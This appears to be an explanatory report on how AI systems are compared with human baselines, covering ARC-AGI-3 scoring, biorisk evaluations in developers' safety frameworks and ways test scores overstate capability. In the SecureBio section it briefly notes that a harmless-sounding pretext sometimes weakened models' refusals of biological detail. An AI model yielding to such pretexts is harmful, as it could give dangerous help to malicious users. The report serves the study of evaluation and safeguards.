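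If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* includes the 1% example as an illustration, but an official run under the paper's rules would probably never produce it. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people do on a level. In this example, ARC Prize would stop the system at about 50 actions and give it a zero, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

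The score for an environment is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In an environment with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels but fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, even though it is the only one of the two that completes the game.

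ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions to penalise brute force, which is trying moves blindly until something works. Squaring makes sense for a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person. It is harder to justify for one that needs 1.5 times as many and scores 44%, because many people who understand a game would also need that many.

### The change of April 2026

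At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best person. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

It gave two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the lowest action count, so using the second-best person as the baseline rewarded luck. The old maximum also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score less than 100%.

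The new baseline is the *upper median* number of actions among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them from fewest actions to most and takes the middle person's count or, when two people are in the middle, the higher of their counts. With either four or five people, the third sets the baseline. If five people complete a level in 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40 actions, the old baseline is 10 and the new one is 15.

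| Actions taken | Score under the old rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 115% |
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 15 | 44% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 56% |
| 40 | 6% | 14% |
| Average | 55% | 80% |

Under either rule, even the people whose results set the baseline have an average score below 100%. If another five people tried the level and failed, the average for all ten would be 28% under the old rule and 40% under the new one.

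The change does not affect the baseline for some of the hardest levels. When only two or three people complete a level, the upper median is still the second-best person's result. Five of the 25 public environments had only two or three finishers, so the baseline stayed the same for their last level, which carries the most weight.

ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI. The small gain for AI makes sense because systems that complete hardly any levels benefit little from an easier baseline. But it is surprising that people gained so little, since any group whose action counts vary widely should gain noticeably. In the invented example above, the human average rises by 25 points. ARC Prize's announcement does not include an average human score that would explain the small human gain.

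The effect of the new maximum also depends on whether the ratio *h/a* is capped before or after it is squared. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a formula for the old rule that caps the ratio at 1 and then squares it, so raising that cap to 1.15 would allow a level score of 132%. The method in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the documentation for people who run the test, squares the ratio first and then caps the level score at 115%. A system reaches that maximum when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an AI agent built for these games, also reports results with a maximum of 115%.

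This affects how much a system can offset a weak score on one level with surplus from others, although its score for the whole environment cannot exceed 100%. With five levels and the maximum score on the first four, a system could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. If the maximum level score were 132%, it could use 68% more. ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median on every level is therefore no longer strictly true.

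### What does an average person score?

The comparison that drew most attention at launch put people at 100% and every leading AI system below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that ARC Prize had measured people and AI systems on different scales. The human figure counts environments that at least two people finished, while the AI figure measures efficiency. People would not have averaged 100% if ARC Prize had scored them the same way as AI systems.

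A pseudonymous forum critic, momom2, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to produce a striking result. Momom2 objected that the paper did not analyse how the average person scores, that the human baselines vary erratically from level to level, and that squaring penalises scores below the baseline too heavily. Momom2 estimated from the paper's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

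The public results support the lower part of that range. Five environments had exactly ten plays each, so ARC Prize's table shows how far every player got. If all 50 plays had matched the baseline on every level completed, their average score would have been about 67% with the official level weights. The true average can't be higher, because unfinished levels limit a player's score for the environment, and slow play would lower it. These five were also easier than most. People finished them in 56% of plays, compared with 40% for the other twenty.

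The charge of p-hacking goes too far, because ARC Prize published the admission rule, the scoring formula and the human results that make this check possible. The correction also would not have changed the conclusion in March 2026. An AI score of less than 1% was far below the average person's, whether that was 40% or 80%. The difference between those two figures became important once AI systems scored above 40%.

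### From 0.37% to 62.7%

When the test launched in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. These scores are so small that a few levels or a minor rule change could alter them and the order of the models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private environments with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer's models. With software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning, Astra scored up to 99.9%.

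Astra had probably overtaken the average participant even with the standard software, although its 62.7% was well short of a human score of 100%. The average person scored at most 67% on the five public environments, which were easier than most of the public set, and ARC Prize made the hidden environments harder still. Astra had not shown that it could finish every environment that at least two people had finished.

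ARC Prize also compared action counts directly, using a run in which Astra could keep its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought even successful systems might need far more exploration.

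The "median human" is the median of the people who completed the level. On early levels, nearly everyone did. On the last level of tr87, 6 of 12 players finished, and the median finisher was the fourth-best of the twelve. Over all the public environments, 42% of plays reached the end, so the median finisher on a last level is in roughly the top fifth of those who tried. On levels that many people don't finish, beating the baseline is therefore a stronger result than beating the median person who tried.

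Pay works in the other direction. ARC Prize paid people for finishing an environment, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to use fewer. If it had paid them for saving actions, some would probably have thought more before moving, and the human baseline would have been harder to beat. Astra's lead was large enough that this might not have changed the overall result, but the experiment did not test it.

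### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

In April, ARC Prize cited the gap between people and AI as proof that AGI had not been achieved: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra closed the gap five months later, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the model AGI.

The two positions are compatible. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A system with that ability should be able to learn these games, so a very low score is evidence against AGI if the test gave the system a fair chance. A high score shows only that the system can learn games of this kind. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

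The definition also doesn't specify which human the system has to match. The average participant made about six attempts, each at a different environment, so the human record on 135 environments combines the successes of hundreds of people. A system that must finish all of them has to match the whole group, which no single participant had to do.

The foundation withholds the label mainly because the test is narrow. Every environment has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Work outside the test often has none of these features, and someone may first have to decide what counts as success. ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. For open-ended innovation, it will be harder to find a human action count for the formula.

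## How do AI developers use expert scores in safety decisions?

Some comparisons between AI models and people lead to restrictions on what anyone can do with a model, although ARC Prize's decision not to call GPT-6 Astra AGI did not. If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may have to add safeguards before releasing it. Developers commit to such safeguards in *frontier safety frameworks*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and they often use human experts' scores to interpret the tests.

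A pass on such a test leads to safeguards or further testing, so a false fail is the more serious error because a capable model may receive neither. A false pass means some extra testing for the developer and perhaps some frustration for biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, notes that developers may therefore err toward sending too many models for closer assessment.

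This also changes which faults in a human baseline matter most. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that careless or badly paid participants produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A baseline set by outstanding experts can do more harm, because a model might be useful to a beginner long before it matches them.

Developers may also need to look beyond the average score, since a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm. In an invented example from the standard, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% on its best run. If the threshold were 60%, the best run would exceed it even though the average would not.

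### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A low score rules out a capability only if the test is easier than the real task, and a high score confirms it only if the test is at least as demanding as the real task. For example, someone who can't boil an egg can't run a restaurant kitchen, but being able to boil one doesn't show that they can.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of an imaginary multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores lower than these novices almost certainly can't solve laboratory problems as well as an expert. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that it can, so the developer has to test further.

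The Frontier Model Forum describes a more permissive threshold. If a novice using the model still performs far below experts on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the model has not removed the obstacle those tasks pose. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices using the model perform near expert level.

Suppose experts average 85% on a test and a novice using the model scores 70%. A threshold set at the expert average could clear the model, while one set at the novice level would lead to more tests. If the harmful task requires only a little more skill than a novice has, the expert threshold would wrongly clear the model.

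Matching experts on a written test doesn't prove that a model has the capability being assessed. Experts who score 80% can usually also handle equipment, notice when an experiment is going wrong and recognise bad advice. A model with the same score may not be able to give a beginner any of those abilities, and the beginner may not know what to ask it.

Developers often test in stages. They may begin by comparing a new model with older ones they have already judged safe. If it is more capable, they can test it for "bottleneck" abilities, which specialists believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. Expert scores are most useful at this stage. If the model seems to remove every bottleneck, developers can have novices carry out part of a simulated threat, with and without the model's help.

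### Novices, trained people and experts

Safety frameworks describe the people a model might help, who are usually not the people whose performance sets the baseline. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated biological risk "medium" if a model meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat, and "high" if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to do so. The higher rating concerned less skilled people because beginners need much more help from a model to succeed, and they far outnumber experts.

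The Frontier Model Forum included Anthropic's policy in its survey of frameworks. The Forum's standard example of a threshold in these frameworks is the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy such weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat help for a malicious novice as one way a model could become high-risk.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives the industry's shared threshold, which also concerns non-experts. A model reaches it if it significantly enables them compared with the other resources they could use. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find should not reach the threshold, however well it scores.

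These descriptions leave testers a lot of room for interpretation. Someone who took one biology course and someone with an engineering degree could both count as having a basic technical background, but they would need different help. "Significantly" also has no numerical definition. Two developers could therefore adopt the same wording and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### The missing expert score for o1-preview

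In September 2024, OpenAI rated its new model o1-preview a medium risk, up from low for GPT-4o. Under its framework at the time, a high rating would have stopped the release until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI argued that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace", and cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
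|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding faults in laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with web search |
| Practical knowledge that papers often leave out | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios: predicting the results of multi-step experiments | 39% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

The system card, OpenAI's published report on o1-preview's safety tests, left out the experts' 79%, although ProtocolQA's designers had published it. Readers could see that o1-preview had improved on GPT-4o's 57%, but not that it scored about as well as experts who could search the web. An outside critic argued that the result could not support OpenAI's conclusion, because a test can rule out a capability only if the model clearly fails it.

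Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the model and experts, but the conditions differed. Experts used specialist software and typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question, breaking it into smaller problems. The model had to answer in one go without the software. However, the test's designers thought the experts could have done better with more effort, and the US AI Safety Institute found no clear benefit when it gave models such software. The test's difficulty is a more serious problem for OpenAI's argument. Its designers wrote it to measure help with professional research, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

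Earlier results from OpenAI suggested that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. On a set of long written questions, novices scored 20% to 30% with the internet alone and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself, but it may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The medium rating could have been correct despite the missing baseline, because answering multiple-choice questions as well as an expert is different from coaching a beginner through an experiment. But OpenAI had cited the tests to rule out that coaching ability, and the published scores didn't show whether the model had it. OpenAI was developing a hands-on test with Los Alamos National Laboratory at the time, and released o1-preview without results from it.

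### What a safety report should say about people

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard published in August 2025, builds on a checklist that one of its authors wrote for reading such reports. It calls for details of who took part, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full marks, a report must also include how the testers motivated people and how long a typical question took them. It must disclose any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test, such as people answering only the questions in their own field.

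The developer's own report must include all of this, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to include the 79% for ProtocolQA. A developer can leave out a human baseline if it explains why, and one acceptable reason is that weaker models already score far above experts. It must then give another comparison, such as an earlier model's score. The standard warns that comparing each model with an earlier one can let small increases add up unnoticed. If every new model scores three points more than a predecessor that the developer judged safe, the tenth will score 30 points more than the original, even though no single increase looked alarming.

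Developers should also say which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they decided this in advance. In the standard's example, an imaginary developer agrees to raise a model's risk rating if the model meets three of five conditions. One condition, which would not be enough by itself, is that the model beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks. Another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

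*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7, which included stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, but readers couldn't tell what combination of results would have led to a different decision.

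The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test. Even so, the chart had seemed to show steady improvement, and with the expert scores added it suggested that such scores could no longer rule out much risk.

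All three authors also helped write the standard, and the companies published their reports before it existed. The assessment is therefore a fair guide to what readers could learn from the reports, but not to whether the companies would have met the standard if they had tried.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Gemini experts had taken a harder form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can advise on practical problems in a virology laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common publicly described benchmarks in developers' evaluations of biological risk.

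*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them together contributed more than 500 questions from their own work, and other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

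Virologists can be highly skilled in one method and barely know another, so SecureBio gave each expert in its human baseline questions matched to their declared specialities. The experts could use the internet and averaged 22.1%.

That score is surprisingly low for specialists answering questions in their own field, partly because a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement in a list to earn the mark. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the expert gets all five right only 22% of the time. A test-taker who is right about 88% of the time on each statement would score 52%, so a model can double the experts' score without knowing twice as much.

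A test that asks for one correct answer per question, rather than all of them, can also hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of the VCT with a single correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the version SecureBio recommends, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report.

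| Model | VCT score | Virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

The last column compares the model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions, which is fairer than comparing a model's score on all 322 questions with the experts' average on selected ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist by the same method in February 2024, seven months before the dispute over o1-preview.

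The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, so the test partly measures how well someone predicts expert consensus. SecureBio suggests that models predict that consensus well because they have learned from the writing of a whole field, while a single virologist draws on one career. A researcher with a laboratory problem would normally ask several colleagues, who together might score well above 22%.

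### When a model outscores every expert

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The later version outscored every expert on the VCT. Of the models SecureBio had previously tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this. The later version also beat all the experts on a test of general laboratory methods and a test about selected human pathogens. On a fourth test, of very rare specialist knowledge, it beat every expert but one, who had answered only two questions, too few for a reliable comparison.

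The results were less decisive on tasks that required the model to use biological software as well as answer questions. On one set of three tasks, it beat the median expert, but at least one other model scored higher on each task. On another set, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found that the models usually gave general direction but withheld practical detail, though a harmless-sounding reason could sometimes weaken a refusal. SecureBio judged that withholding this detail probably limits how much the models help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice on what to work on. A threshold set for novices could miss that kind of help. The biologists did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so a determined user might get more from the models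 than they did.

Once a model has outscored every expert tested, developers cannot use the human baseline to clear it as safe or to distinguish it from an even more capable successor. A larger group of virologists might include someone who scores higher, but that would not make the model less useful to a novice. To measure how useful it is, testers have to observe novices using it.

### Novices in a laboratory

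*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group they were in. The tasks stood in for skills that someone could misuse.

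The main measure was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, and the developers' safety classifiers were off.

The result is very uncertain because there were so few successes. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

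Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

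Whether such an effect is "significant" under a framework depends on how the developer measures it. If AI help multiplied the 6.6% success rate by 2.62, about 17% of novices would complete the core sequence. The gain would be less than 11 percentage points, far below the 30 points in the imaginary developer's rule. But more than twice as many people would have the skills, which a developer might well consider too many.

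On written tasks, AI help had a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers.

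Participants in the laboratory had the same difficulty, and they also had to do the work by hand. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although more than two-thirds of VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check this.

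The trial gives some support to OpenAI's 2024 claim that models could not replace hands-on skills, since even the stronger models of 2025 produced no clear increase in completed work. The trial is weak evidence about GPT-5.5 or later models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and newer models may explain procedures better or make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, which a safety threshold has to cover.

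## When does a passing score overstate what an AI system can do?

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on practical laboratory questions, but it gave the novices in the laboratory trial no clear advantage. A virologist with that score would probably be a great help to a beginner, but a person's score is evidence about far more than the questions on the test. Anyone who expected more from o3 was probably interpreting its score as if it were a person's.

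### Why examinations work for people

Two hundred questions can't cover everything an anaesthetist will face. Examiners can rely on a sample because people who do well in one broad ability, such as reasoning, tend to do well in others, such as memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this the *positive manifold*.

How well a score predicts an untested ability depends on how strongly that ability correlates with the tested one. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve and that a candidate is one standard deviation above average on the tested one. If the correlation is 0.7, this candidate has about a 16% chance of being below average on the untested one. The chance rises to 38% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 50% if there is no correlation.

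These correlations describe differences between people, and the psychologists who found them did not study AI systems. Models' scores on different benchmarks also correlate with each other, but *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may only reflect model size and the amount of training data. The correlation between benchmarks helps predict which of two models will do better on a third test, but it is much less help in predicting whether a model that matches nurses on one test will match them on another.

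People's skills also build on each other. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which gives this example, observes that AI models routinely have the advanced skill without the basic one. A student who can explain a concept can usually apply it too, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests of a concept and then fail to use it.

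Examiners leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do, because testing it takes time and doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones. No medical board, for example, tests whether candidates can remember in the afternoon a patient they met that morning. An AI system may lack these untested abilities without scoring any lower on the exam.

### The same total from opposite answers

On the five-item Angoff test, a model that answers only the three hardest items correctly scores 60%, just below the 62% cut. With ten items at each level of difficulty, the cut is 31 out of 50, and a model could reach it by answering only the 30 hardest items and one easier item correctly.

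| Items | Borderline candidate | Model with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten easiest | 9 | 1 |
| Next ten | 8 | 0 |
| Next ten | 6 | 10 |
| Next ten | 5 | 10 |
| Ten hardest | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 31 |

The borderline candidate and the model would perform very differently in a job where 80% of cases resemble the 20 easiest items and the other 20% resemble the rest. The candidate would handle about 77% of cases correctly, and the model 24%.

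This example is extreme. In the best-known study of the problem, models usually did better on easy questions than on hard ones, as people do, but still made errors on questions people consider very easy.

### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open research project BLOOM. The tasks were to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and rearrange information, for example by shortening the sessions in a conference schedule.

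Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, representing the estimated percentage of people who would fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. The scores are based on participants' expectations, so they measure perceived difficulty more directly than actual failure rates.

Models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for nearly every combination of model family and task. Yet models made some errors at almost every difficulty level, however easy. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60%, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

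A model can reach a pass mark by getting better at hard questions without fixing its errors on easy ones. A teacher who saw a pupil's total rise this way would assume the pupil had already mastered the basics.

The wrong answers also changed as developers improved their models. Early models often produced nothing that counted as an answer, while later ones gave plausible but false answers. A pass mark based on the number of correct answers treats a blank and a confident mistake alike, though a pharmacist would much prefer the blank. Users do not reliably catch the mistakes either. People who checked the models' answers for Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong ones, and the risk of this was reasonably low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

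In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues found similar lapses in four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers chose such pairs to show that the problem persisted, so the examples aren't evidence of how common it was. All four models date from 2024, and today's leading models may well unscramble "myyum" correctly.

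*Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* describes SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions that Salesforce, a business software company, built specifically to test for this kind of error. One question changes the riddle in which a man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. In Salesforce's version the boat holds all three, so he needs a single trip, but two leading reasoning models of the time recited the usual solution.

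Models that reason at length before answering scored about 30% higher on SIMPLE than earlier models. When asked "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?", o3-mini distinguished the question from the usual riddle but still answered incorrectly. When set to reason for longer, it correctly answered that Thanksgiving comes first on the calendar. More reasoning can reduce errors on easy questions as well as hard ones.

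The newest model in Salesforce's published results is o3-mini, from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions are public and newer models may have trained on them. Some of the questions are also harder than the word "easy" suggests. Salesforce included a question if it expected at least 10% of high-school students to solve it with pen and paper in an hour. It says most are easier than that, but nine in ten students might fail the hardest ones.

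### When average people outrank experts

The same mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models helps explain why the Policy Lab's scale at first ranked average people above domain experts. The scale, which is closely related to Epoch's Capabilities Index, counts a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it, even if people find it easy. Dropping 8 of the 38 benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense, produced a more sensible ranking.

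| Group | Capability | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Not by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The dropped tests had raised average people's position because models had struggled with such tests, so anyone who did well on them received a high capability score. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, nine people without specialist training averaged 84%. Three volunteers scored 100% on a visual physics test.

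Missing data explains part of the reversal, since few experts had taken the common-sense tests. When the Policy Lab filled the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should have. The Lab expects that real scores would probably correct the rest, so the reversal is not evidence that experts lack common sense. But good scores on the common-sense tests raised average people so far partly because models found those tests harder than people did.

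Removing the awkward benchmarks makes the scale easier to read, but it also removes many of the tests on which models did worst compared with people. The claim that models passed the average human in late 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests. The Policy Lab states this restriction and warns that scoring as well as domain experts doesn't mean a model can replace them.

### Lawyers and doctors

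In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for new American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The researcher Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that this rank applied to a comparison with candidates at a February sitting, many of whom were retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

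The correction lowered GPT-4's rank, but its score of 298 out of 400 was still above the pass mark in every state that used the exam. The choice of reference group misled anyone who took "top 10%" to mean outstanding legal skill. Even with a better reference group, a pass wouldn't show that GPT-4 was fit to practise, because that also depends on abilities the exam doesn't test.

Sühr and colleagues call this risk false certification. They mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Nothing suggests that the lawyers trusted the system because of an exam result. But the case shows a weakness that bar examiners have little reason to test for, since few law graduates would invent a judgment and a convincing citation for it.

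Medical examinations raise the same doubts about newer models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in 2026, reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions about changing scientific knowledge or requiring Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability given new evidence).

Genetic counsellors routinely use family history to revise the probability that someone carries a disease. Suppose a woman has a one-in-two chance of being a carrier, and each son of a carrier has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the disease. If she has two healthy sons, her chance of being a carrier falls to one in five. A model could miss every question of this kind and still pass easily if the test included only a few. The study cautions against equating its results with clinical reliability.

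A high score on hard cases can also overstate what an AI system can do. Margondai and colleagues describe a system that diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not search the web or consult colleagues, and people with a commercial interest in the system ran the study. The journal also publishes such cases because they are unusual. A doctor who solved most of them could surely handle a chest infection, but an AI system would need a separate test to show that it could.

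A system that can identify the right diagnosis may still fail to communicate it to a patient. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. By themselves, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of written cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources of information. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about details that patients forget to mention.

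A good result may not recur when a model repeats the same task. *Beyond accuracy*, also from 2026, evaluated 12 models for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. If a model finishes two runs perfectly and fails the third, its accuracy on completed runs is 100%, but its success rate is 67%. Testers who ran it only once would have a two-in-three chance of seeing a perfect result.

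Examinations are also short compared with the work they stand for. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Testers who had stopped at two hours would have concluded that the agents were far better than the experts. These results, which Margondai and colleagues take from the AI Index, predate large improvements in how long agents can work, so the point at which experts overtake agents has probably moved.

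### Practice on the test

A student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without understanding the subject. An AI system can do the same if the test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data, a problem called *contamination*. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, shows signs of it. In a study cited by Margondai and colleagues, models given only the description of a bug named the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remembered some of the answers.

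Keeping the questions secret prevents this kind of memorisation but doesn't rule out practice on similar ones. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colours. Yet while working on a puzzle, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

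This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, as *ARC-AGI-3* concludes. It doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, because the code appears in public material about the test. ARC Prize suspects a less direct route, in which a developer has a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it, but doesn't estimate how much it raised scores.

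A model trained in this way can solve the puzzles, so a pass supports the claim that it is good at them. But the designers wanted to know whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule. The people who took the test had not practised on millions of examples, so the human baseline and the model's score measure different things.

Test scores could overstate what an AI system can do long before language models existed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC-AGI, recalls that developers could work out the general solution to a type of intelligence-test question and write it into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. A high score on those questions reflected the programmer's intelligence.

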